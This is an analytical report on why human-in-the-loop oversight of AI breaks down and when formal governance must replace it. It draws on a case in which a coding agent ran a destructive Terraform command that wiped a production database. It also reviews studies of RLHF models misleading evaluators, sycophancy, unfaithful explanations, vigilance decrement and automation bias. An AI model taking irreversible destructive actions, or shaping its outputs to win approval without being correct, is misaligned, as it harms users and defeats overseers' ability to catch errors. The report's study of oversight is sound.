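# Why human-in-the-loop oversight breaks down in complex AI systems, and when formal governance must replace it

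## What human-in-the-loop oversight means and what it is meant to do

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning a person to watch what the system does and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Company policies and AI products rely on this oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems classed as high-risk under the law. Its best-known form is the *human in the loop*, in which a person must approve or can change each decision before it takes effect.

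### A deleted database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community whose courses have drawn more than 100,000 people. Late one evening he was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The agent used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records everything it has built in a "state file", and its "destroy" command deletes whatever that file lists. Grigorev teaches Terraform and knew this well. But he was working on a new laptop and the state file was still on his old one, so Terraform started from an empty record and began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to remove only the duplicates.

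In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes fetching an archive with the real state file from the old computer, which the agent unpacked over the current one without his noticing. The agent then printed a message that it could not finish the deletions one by one and would run "terraform destroy" instead, which would be cleaner. This seemed logical to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates, so he let it run. The state file now listed the live system, so the command deleted the course database, with two and a half years of student submissions, along with the servers, the network and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours later.

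The loss began with a small setup mistake on the new laptop (Fortune, 2026), but an expert could have stopped it later. He read the dangerous command in plain text and approved it.

In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview on a software vendor's site, Grigorev says he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, and he remembers the command as a suggestion that he accepted. A prompt showing only the command probably wouldn't have stopped him, because he had seen the command and thought it sensible. A list of the resources about to be deleted might well have. Terraform normally prints such a list and waits for a typed "yes", but Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips that confirmation.

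### The terms

Because the prompts were off, Grigorev was a *human on the loop*, someone who watches a system act by itself and may step in. He would have been a human in the loop if they had been on. Either way, he was the *overseer*, the person assigned to check, approve, correct or stop the system, and also its user, with a website to finish. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns against treating "human in the loop" as a safeguard that is either present or absent, because a person's information, time and workload differ at each point where a designer might place them.

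Verification is the act of checking that a system or its output is what it should be. Grigorev relied on *informal human verification*, a person's judgement that an output looks right, made without a set procedure, a measured error rate or an independent test. *Formal verification*, at the other extreme, is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a system or output meets a written specification. *Assurance* is the wider work of justifying, with evidence, a claim that a system will fail no more often than a stated bound. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from engineering principles developed for computer systems that pose significant risks, and consider how to apply them to machine learning. The judgement "That looks logical" covered one command on one evening, whereas an assurance claim covers all future commands and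 states a number that later experience can prove wrong.

A glance is not enough to check a system with *deep functionality*, meaning one whose results depend on more internal steps, knowledge or search than its user can see or redo in the time available. Depth depends on the user and how much time they have as much as on the software. The same agent can be deep for someone with ten seconds to check it and shallow for the same person the next morning with the logs open. Grigorev's case is mild, because he could have read the state file. He says himself that he could have checked, but he had no inkling that there was anything to check.

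Data & Society (2026), a research institute that studied AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, calls the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Here, the goal was to remove the duplicates, and the plan was to use Terraform to undo its own work. Both were reasonable, but the execution went wrong because of which file was in which folder, a detail that was in neither the goal nor the plan.

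### Where the idea comes from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three lineages, each with a different job for the human.

The idea of an operator who prevents unintended harm while a machine does most of the work comes from aviation. It developed around fairly narrow machines. As Manheim and Homewood note in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), crews may use automatic flight guidance only at specified altitudes and speeds and in specified weather, and they monitor it throughout. Alert fatigue and miscommunication still lead to failures.

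One meaning of "human in the loop", a person who authorises a consequential act, comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Accuracy is only part of the reason for requiring that person, since many people who want a human to decide on the use of force would still want this if the machine aimed better.

In machine learning, the human in the loop was someone who labelled data, rated outputs or corrected a model so that it could learn. The stakes of any single judgement are usually low, because one wrong label among thousands does little damage and nobody relies on the labeller to prevent an accident.

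An approval prompt in an AI agent combines the three jobs in one click. The user is supposed to spot the harm and authorise the action, and the click may also become training data. The user seldom has training like a pilot's, and the agent has nothing like an autopilot's list of permitted conditions. Mitchell and colleagues worry that if developers count a tired person's approval as evidence of good work, training can push the system towards confident-sounding, skimmable output that tired people approve. They present this as a potential feedback loop and do not measure it in a deployed system.

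### Three purposes that can come apart

Most people think of human oversight as a way to catch errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding versions of this. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder because the system carries on as though nothing were wrong, so the person has to notice the bad output and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person overrides bad outputs and leaves good ones alone reliably enough that the pair does better than either would alone. Grigorev caught an error when he saw a hundred resources where he expected five or six, but he missed another about an hour later, when nothing on the screen looked odd.

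Human oversight is also meant to protect people's rights. Article 14 of the AI Act, reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), names risks to fundamental rights alongside risks to health and safety. The hope, as Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, is that people are better than software at weighing ethical considerations and social norms, and at judging unusual individual cases. An overseer may therefore need to intervene even when the system has made no technical mistake. For example, a scoring model can be accurate across thousands of applicants and still treat one of them unfairly.

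The remaining purpose is to ensure that someone must explain the decision and bear the consequences. This depends on the first purpose more than organisations tend to admit. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that it is not legitimate to credit or blame people for outputs that they cannot themselves verify as correct or wrong, at least within a range of certainty fixed beforehand. If that is right, a signature from someone who could not have known the output was wrong does little more than determine who gets blamed. Gaube and colleagues similarly criticise arrangements that give a person responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

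Grigorev's case shows that human oversight can provide answerability without preventing harm. He wrote that the loss of the database was his fault, and he repeated this in the interview.

### Preventing failures and finding them

Sterz and colleagues define oversight to include both intervening while a system runs and reversing its faulty decisions afterwards. Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight from control. *Control* is operational, takes place before or during a system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. *Oversight* either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and management, and it detects failures, remedies them, or changes incentives so that fewer happen next time. A dose limit programmed into a medical infusion pump is control, while a bank exercises oversight when it discovers a fraudulent payment and reverses it. Oversight is adequate in the bank's case only because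 the bank can still get the money back. Some oversight is preventive, such as an alarm that alerts a person to an anomaly, but it prevents a failure only if that person has a control they can use.

Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the boundary between control and oversight is not sharp. A manager can describe a production line with a human quality inspector at the end as an automated line plus separate oversight, or as one system with a human in the loop, and the factory is the same either way. Manheim and Homewood ask only that the documentation state which method applies and how it achieves its goal. The distinction is useful for judging whether a proposed check will stop a failure or only find it later. If it only finds it later, someone needs to make sure the damage is reversible. In Grigorev's case, control failed when he let the command run, and the remedy worked because Amazon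 had kept a copy he did not know about.

Manheim and Homewood also give what may be the best argument for keeping a human in the loop. Control needs either limits written in advance or a person who judges on the spot what to allow. A car's fuel injection runs without a supervisor because engineers can describe every situation in which its limits must hold. Where the limits are incomplete, because the context changes or the range of possible actions is open-ended, someone has to judge in real time. Mitchell and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AI agents. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions beforehand, and testing before release will miss some failures.

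The argument is sound, but it establishes only that somebody must judge while the system runs and leaves open whether anybody can. Manheim and Homewood hold that live human oversight is possible only when the person understands the system and its outputs and can step in before the harm occurs, and an open-ended system makes both requirements harder to meet. Slowing the machine to a human pace would help, but *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that the system would then lose the speed or scope that made it worth having.

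It is also easy to rely on live judgement when a written limit would be enough. "Do not delete this database" is an easy rule to write, and Grigorev afterwards turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's own settings.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, treat reducing risk as the main objective of oversight. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

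*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, the freedom to disregard the ranking may be enough. A broken stop button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Grigorev could interrupt the agent, and had done so earlier that evening, though Terraform had already created some of the unwanted resources by then. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists restoring a safe state among the things an overseer must be able to do, but Grigorev could not do this without Amazon's help once the backups were gone.

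*Epistemic access* means sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would cause. This condition failed most plainly. Grigorev knew what "terraform destroy" does in general, but he did not know what it would do that night because he had missed the swapped file. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes the general problem: a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in its details.

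Sterz and colleagues use *self-control* to mean that the person can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through. Exhaustion can take it away, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Nothing in Grigorev's account shows that he lacked self-control in this sense, although it was around eleven at night and he describes himself as half-watching the website. He could have lacked it if he had faced, say, fifty permission prompts and *approval fatigue* (the decline in scrutiny as routine requests pile up) had set in.

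*Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the overseer's role. The overseer must want to reduce the risk and must not give other interests undue weight. Malice is the obvious violation, but role conflict is more common. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both recruit the best candidates and police the fairness of the recruiting software. Grigorev had a small conflict of this kind when he overruled the agent's recommendation of a separate setup for the new site to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. His wish as a user to have the job done cheaply and quickly conflicted with the slow, uneventful process he should have wanted as the overseer.

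Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. By that standard, Grigorev would not be responsible at the moment of the command, because he lacked the relevant knowledge, yet he considers himself at fault. The conflict can probably be resolved by applying the conditions a few minutes earlier, when he pointed the agent to the archive without checking that the cleanup had finished. He had the knowledge and the power to do otherwise then, and he places his mistake there.

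The four conditions come from conceptual analysis and have no thresholds. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much a given setting needs. A hospital or bank can use the conditions to explain why an overseer failed, but not to judge whether its overseers are good enough. That requires measuring the *catch rate*, the share of a system's errors that an overseer detects and stops.

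This report tests the claim that when a system has deep functionality, its users, including experts, often cannot catch enough of its errors in real time to be the main protection against serious harm. More effort or better intentions would not fix this, because users lack time and knowledge of what the system is doing. If so, the main protection has to come from *formal governance mechanisms*, which are checks with written criteria, required evidence and fixed consequences, such as certification before use, enforced limits during use and audits afterwards. People should keep the decisions that they have the information, time and authority to make. The claim would be wrong if overseers of such systems caught a high share of errors under ordinary working conditions, and it would be of little use if the formal mechanisms missed just as many.

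## Why users, even experts, cannot check a complex system while it runs

The claim that users cannot check a deep system as it works rests on five premises.

1. To verify an output, a user needs a standard of correctness that does not come from the system, access to what produced the output, and time to compare the two.
2. Deep functionality takes away at least one of these while the system runs.
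3. Expertise in the subject does not bring it back.
4. Neither does a quick test of the output, or an explanation from the system.
5. The user can then verify the output only by redoing the work, which uses up most of the time the system saved.

The conclusion is that a user who keeps the benefit of the system cannot verify its outputs in real time.

Premise 1 is slightly too strong. Anyone can check that two numbers multiply to a third without knowing how somebody found them. Access matters when correctness depends on source material, as with a summary, which must be faithful to the documents it summarizes. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, because a system counts as deep only if its user cannot see or redo its steps in the time available. The dispute is over the other three premises, and premise 4 is false for a large class of useful outputs.

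### A case file with one statement missing

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, present premise 5 as a dilemma. They write about policing and general-purpose AI, meaning systems built on large language models that will attempt any task a user can describe in words. To find an error in an AI-written analysis, a reviewer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the system was not needed, or work it out, which repeats the work the system was supposed to take over. They therefore call it incoherent to promise both the time saved by automating analysis and the safety of human judgement over it.

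Suppose a detective inspector must decide whether to keep pursuing a burglary suspect. An AI system has condensed the forty witness statements in the file into a two-page summary. It left out one statement, in which a neighbour reports seeing the suspect's car outside the suspect's house at the time of the burglary. Every sentence in the summary is true. The inspector checks several against the original statements and finds them accurate, but nothing in the summary leads her to the neighbour's statement.

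Suppose each statement takes five minutes to read and the summary would take forty minutes to write, so doing the job by hand takes four hours. If the inspector reads all forty statements to check the summary, she saves forty minutes. If she reads ten at random, she saves over three hours and has a one-in-four chance of opening the neighbour's statement. If she reads none, she saves the full four hours but signs something she cannot vouch for. She can compromise by reading only some of the statements, but her chance of finding the omission rises only in proportion to the number she reads.

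Some measures would partly solve this problem. The police force could require the summary to give one line to each numbered statement, and a short program could confirm that all forty numbers appear. This would catch the missing statement with almost no effort, but it would not catch a line reading "neighbour did not see the burglary" that left out the car. The officer who interviewed the neighbour might spot the gap in a minute, but only because that officer has already done part of the reading.

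Relins and Birks also slightly overstate their case when they call the system's contribution redundant if the reviewer can do the analysis herself. An inspector who reads the whole file may still learn something from a second summary. That would improve accuracy, but governments mostly hope to save time and money. Relins and Birks cite an official British estimate that fully digitising public services, with AI automation as a central means, would be worth over £45 billion a year.

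Relins and Birks contrast complex systems with narrow AI, which does one defined task. A face-matching tool produces a score, and its developers have measured its error rate on photographs with known answers. The officer using it adds context, such as knowing that the matched man was in prison on the day of the crime. Relins and Birks think oversight works here because nobody asks the officer to check the tool's workings. Even in this example, the developers verified the tool before the officer used it.

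### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science described the problem of access before language models existed. Humphreys (2009), writing about computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being the person is. Most computer simulations are so fast and complex that no person or group can reproduce or understand the computation in practice, so adding reviewers doesn't help.

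*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) distinguishes two reasons a person may be unable to check a computation. The person may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the machine discards them too quickly, or may have a record of every step but be unable to check them all in a feasible time. Someone who knows a computer's circuits can account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but could not do so for a large program, even with a complete log. Vendors of AI agents often offer logs as the answer to opacity, but logs solve only the access problem.

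A system can also be opaque because no explicit algorithm links its input to its output, according to *Extending Ourselves*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of an earlier book by Humphreys. Neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training, have this problem and also take too many steps to follow. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) extends the idea of opacity to them. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) says that neither users nor engineers can survey a language model's steps to an output in real time.

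Whether a system is opaque depends on the person using it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, reads Humphreys's "impossible" as a practical limit set by a person's time, money and computing power. The definition is so demanding that even a pocket calculator is opaque to most people, who could not explain how it finds a square root but are right to rely on it. Opacity prevents a user from verifying a result by following the process, but the user may still be able to verify it some other way.

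### What expertise adds

An expert who knows what good answers in a field look like may know no more than anyone else about how a particular system reached its answer. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes how users came to understand their tools less. Someone with a hammer knows why it works, but few drivers know what links the brake pedal to the speed of the car. According to the paper, even domain experts barely know the full flow of events and data that follows from pressing one button. This is an observation that the paper does not measure, but it fits Grigorev, who taught Terraform and did not know which state file it was reading.

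Durán and Formanek argue that good engineering produces some opacity of its own, because modules work by hiding details from the people who use them. They are replying to the philosopher Julian Newman, who considers opacity a symptom of poor software practice and argues that people can find and correct errors in well-structured, modular programs. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity does not come from any shortcoming in the user, in which case more training would not remove it.

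Experts sometimes can't check a system's output because they can't perceive the patterns it relies on. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin imagines a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from pixel patterns invisible to the human eye. The hospital wants the tool because it detects what clinicians can't, so it makes little sense to ask a clinician to confirm its findings by looking. Htin says the burden of checking effectively approaches infinity. A biopsy could settle many such cases, but it is an additional, slower test, and nobody would biopsy every patient the tool had cleared.

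Expertise does help with outputs that look wrong, such as the overlong list of resources that made Grigorev stop the agent. It helps much less with errors that look normal, and an expert's sense of where errors are likely comes from watching people make them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that humans may be poor judges of automation because people and AI build different models of the world. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, cite a field experiment with management consultants that fits this. AI improved their work on many tasks, but on a complex one that was beyond its ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who worked without it. Apparently many of them could not tell that they had crossed the line. (Trials of clinicians using faulty AI test the same weakness more directly.)

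### When checking is easier than producing

A sudoku that takes an hour to solve can take a minute to check. Jason Wei (2025) collects many similar examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, yet *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that checking a proposed answer takes a split second. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) adds code that users can run, web links they can click and proofs that software called a proof assistant can check. If most AI outputs were like these examples, users could easily check deep systems and premise 4 would fail.

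Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same idea to plans, schedules and other designs. If a conventionally engineered tool can confirm that a design meets the requirements, it does not matter how an AI system produced it. They note, however, that a design may be so original that the tool cannot analyse it, as when an aerodynamic simulator cannot handle an aeroplane with different left and right sides. They add that there may be no reliable way to analyse strategies, in games or in the real world.

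Wei also lists tasks that take at least as long to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose but years to test.

| Output | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | Multiply the factors | Almost nothing |
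| Timetable | Compare it with the list of rules | Rules that nobody wrote down |
| Machine-checked proof | Run the proof assistant | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Program | Run tests | Inputs that no test covers |
| Summary | Read the sources | Little, but the reading is most of the work |
| Forecast | Wait for the event | Whether "70% likely" was right, since one event cannot settle it |
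| Strategy | Carry it out | What the alternatives would have achieved |

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* offers a reason why people first think of cases where verification is easy. The intuition comes from computer science, where people spend a lot of time on a class of problems called NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes a better version of the objection in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Leike concedes that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large body of code, but says that confirming a possible bug a second AI model has pointed out is much easier than finding it. If a second model told the inspector that statement 31 put the suspect's car somewhere else, she could open that statement and check within five minutes. This largely resolves the dilemma for errors that something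 else has already found.

A second model helps less when it reports nothing. The summary may be complete, or both models may have missed the same statement, and the inspector can't tell which unless she knows how often the second model fails to report a missing statement. Somebody would have to measure that, for example by deliberately removing statements from summaries and counting how many removals the model reports.

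Easy checks can also falsely reassure users when they cover only part of what matters. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 experiment on programming tasks chosen because automated tests could measure success. Programs that passed the tests were often still unfit for use.

Premise 4 should therefore cover only outputs that have no easy and reasonably complete check. This correction does little to strengthen the case for human oversight, though. If an output can be checked by multiplying two numbers or comparing a timetable with its rules, a program can check every output without fatigue, and a person's glance adds very little.

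### Outputs trained to win approval

Wei argues that AI will be best at tasks with fast, objective checks, because developers can use those checks to train the system. For other tasks, developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The system can raise its score by giving more correct answers, but also by making wrong answers look correct.

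*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the people who judge the outputs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct. They could see which answer an AI system had chosen and its argument for that choice. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements. The AI models had about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even for 2024.

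After RLHF, the evaluators approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. On programs, overall approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, and approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. On the reading questions, where Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other.

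The evaluators spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain their mistakes. Some wrong programs passed every test they wrote, and the code had become harder to read, which made the evaluators more dependent on those tests. During training, the model was rewarded for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

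Later work has weakened the finding. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code. The code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000, so the model usually could not have worked out the answer. The reward models were given no story. Under those conditions a model can only guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues retrained one of the reading setups with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward.

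They did not repeat the human study, and they corrected only one of the three setups. The code also truncated about 30% of the programming problems, but they said they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the programming result. The original team replied that truncation is common in training, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates real supervisors, who have no time to read long sources.

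The increase on the reading questions is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The figures from before RLHF are more reliable because they do not depend on the disputed training step. Before RLHF, experienced evaluators who were paid to be right approved between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs. Both versions of the model got these questions wrong, so they may have been harder than average. Lack of time is also a simple explanation for the errors on the reading task, since evaluators had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage that takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read.

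Chandna and colleagues also agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback. Konrad and colleagues cite OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025, after sycophantic behaviour had reached the public. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Reviewers who trust a conclusion more because it is well argued may therefore put more trust in less accurate answers.

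### Explanations and interpretability

A user who cannot follow a system's steps can ask it to explain them. Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost anything, but they generate it in the same way as the answer. Relins and Birks review studies from 2023 and 2025 which found that these explanations often omit the factors that determined the output, including in commercial models under realistic conditions. Konrad and colleagues cite a similar result for reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. When researchers put hints in the questions, the models often used them without mentioning them.

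The inspector could ask why the neighbour's statement is missing only if she knew it was missing. Otherwise, she would get an explanation of why the summary includes what it does, which might be entirely accurate and still not help her. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that an explanation has to address the listener's beliefs, including the false ones. The reason Grigorev's agent gave for its destroy command did not correct his mistaken belief about what the state file contained.

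Explanations are more useful when they contain something a person or program can check independently. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a bank that rejects a loan application and says it would have approved it if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. A program can compare that statement with the bank's lending policy and reject the decision if the two conflict. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such explanations can be manipulated too. A page reference in a summary similarly lets readers check the source, but only for what the summary includes.

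*Interpretability* research studies the computations inside a system to try to avoid relying on the system's own account. Konrad and colleagues accept that this can reveal failures that ordinary tests miss, and that it may be the most direct way to detect deceptive goals. But they reject the further demand that understanding a model's internals should decide whether anyone may use it, which they call the *open-box fallacy*. They argue that such understanding is unnecessary when people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient when nobody has limited the system's use, monitors it or is accountable for it. They cite a clinical study in which a model's answers often failed to use hazard information that researchers could detect inside it. The gap between detection and output was 53 percentage points.

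Wen and colleagues also tried to flag bad programs with a method that reads a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on wrong programs from their own RLHF model. Even a detector that worked would be an automatic check with its own error rate, and the user would have to take its verdict on trust.

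Konrad and colleagues would rather authorise AI the way societies authorise surgeons, relying on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results and a procedure for withdrawing the licence, without inspecting the surgeon's thoughts. For uses where no adequate check exists, they would forbid AI from making consequential decisions alone but still allow it to support a named, accountable person. That fallback is hard to reconcile with the dilemma, because naming a person does not make the output any easier to check.

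Durán and Formanek argue that people can justifiably believe the results of an opaque computation if there is evidence that it is reliable. They look for this evidence outside the process, in tests against known results, checks that small changes in the assumptions do not overturn the answer, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge of the subject. Relins and Birks doubt that this approach transfers to general-purpose AI, because the tasks keep changing and results from one setting are weak evidence about the next.

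For a single, stable task, it seems possible to settle the doubt with a test. A police force could take 200 closed cases, have officers mark the statements that mattered, run the system on the files and count how many of those statements it left out. The result would apply only to that kind of file and that version of the system, so a new version would need a new test. The test might take several officers weeks, so the inspector reading a summary cannot run it before she signs.

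## How attention, trust and skill fail in people who supervise automation

Some checks are slow, such as comparing a summary with forty witness statements, but people also get quick ones wrong. A radar operator only has to notice a dot on a screen, and a radiologist has the whole mammogram in front of her. In these jobs, people's attention drifts when nothing happens, they come to trust a machine that is usually right, and they lose skills they no longer use.

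### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. The review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that he built a simulated radar display, the "Clock Test", and had people watch it for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Mackworth published the first results in 1948, and many later experiments confirmed this decline, known as the *vigilance decrement*. It was typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

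*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) also describes the remedies Mackworth tried. A half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or information about how well people were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so a policy that only tells reviewers to stay alert relies on a method that failed when Mackworth tested it.

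After 75 years of research, psychologists still disagree about the cause of this decline. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, they may want more evidence before they report one, or they may stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case. The half-hour figure doesn't always hold either. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that performance hardly declined in some experiments with many displays and several hours of watching, although people missed plenty of signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, it declined from the first signal. Reviewing AI-written reports is more varied than watching a clock hand, so the exact timings probably don't transfer.

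People also miss rare things even when they can look for as long as they like. In a laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, in a single laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six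 found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

Psychologists describe such results with two numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The *criterion*, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. Let H be the share of targets that the person reports, F the share of non-targets that the person wrongly reports, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then:

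d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In the clinic, the hit rate (H) was 0.70 and the false-alarm rate (F) was 0.20, so d′ = 1.37 and c = 0.16. In the laboratory, H was 0.88 and F was 0.27, so d′ = 1.79 and c = −0.28. The higher c in the clinic means the radiologists wanted more evidence there, but the lower d′ suggests they were also worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. This separation of the two effects is rough, because the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant and the clinic figures pool 14 readers.

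*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion when targets were rare, but no reliable change in sensitivity. This suggests that rarity alone should affect only the criterion, and that part of the gap in the mammography study may come from other differences between the clinic and the laboratory. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, though they point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real.

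Caruso and colleagues found that professionals were about as susceptible as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so journals may have favoured striking results and the true effect may be smaller. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback that helps people stay alert through a long watch can therefore make them more reluctant to report a rare target.

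As an AI system improves, its overseer encounters errors less often. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of them wrong, and its overseer performs like the radiologists in the clinic. She catches 70 of the 100 errors and misses 30. She also rejects 1,980 of the 9,900 good outputs. If half the outputs were wrong and she performed like the radiologists in the laboratory, she would catch 4,400 errors and miss 600. The better system is still much safer, even though she catches a smaller share of its errors. But she now makes 10,000 checks to catch 70 errors, and raises about 28 false alarms for each error she catches. She or her manager might understandably begin to doubt that the checks are worthwhile.

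### Trusting a system that is usually right

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or rely on its lack of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. *Complacency* is the related habit of checking a system less because it has given little trouble. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. People supervised an automated system while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, those whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose system varied in reliability.

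When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. This suggests that complacency comes largely from how people divide their attention. They pay less attention to a system that seems steady because something else needs it more. The result is encouraging for overseers with nothing else to do, though Mackworth's participants also had only one task and still missed signals. Most AI users have other work. Grigorev was half-watching a website while his agent ran, and people who approve an agent's actions all day also face approval fatigue.

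Some of this trust is reasonable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators whose systems fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so 10 million hours is 125 careers. Almost everyone who stops checking such a system will retire without seeing it fail. When it does fail, the operator will have had no experience that would lead them to expect it.

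Pilots follow faulty automation even when they have the information needed to catch the error. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum opinion piece, cites classic flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55% in such situations.

A study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how quickly this can happen. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

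The higher figures come from cases where the readers had a correct suggestion, so the drop overstates how much worse they did than they would have alone. The researchers also wrote the suggestions themselves rather than using a real AI product, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases.

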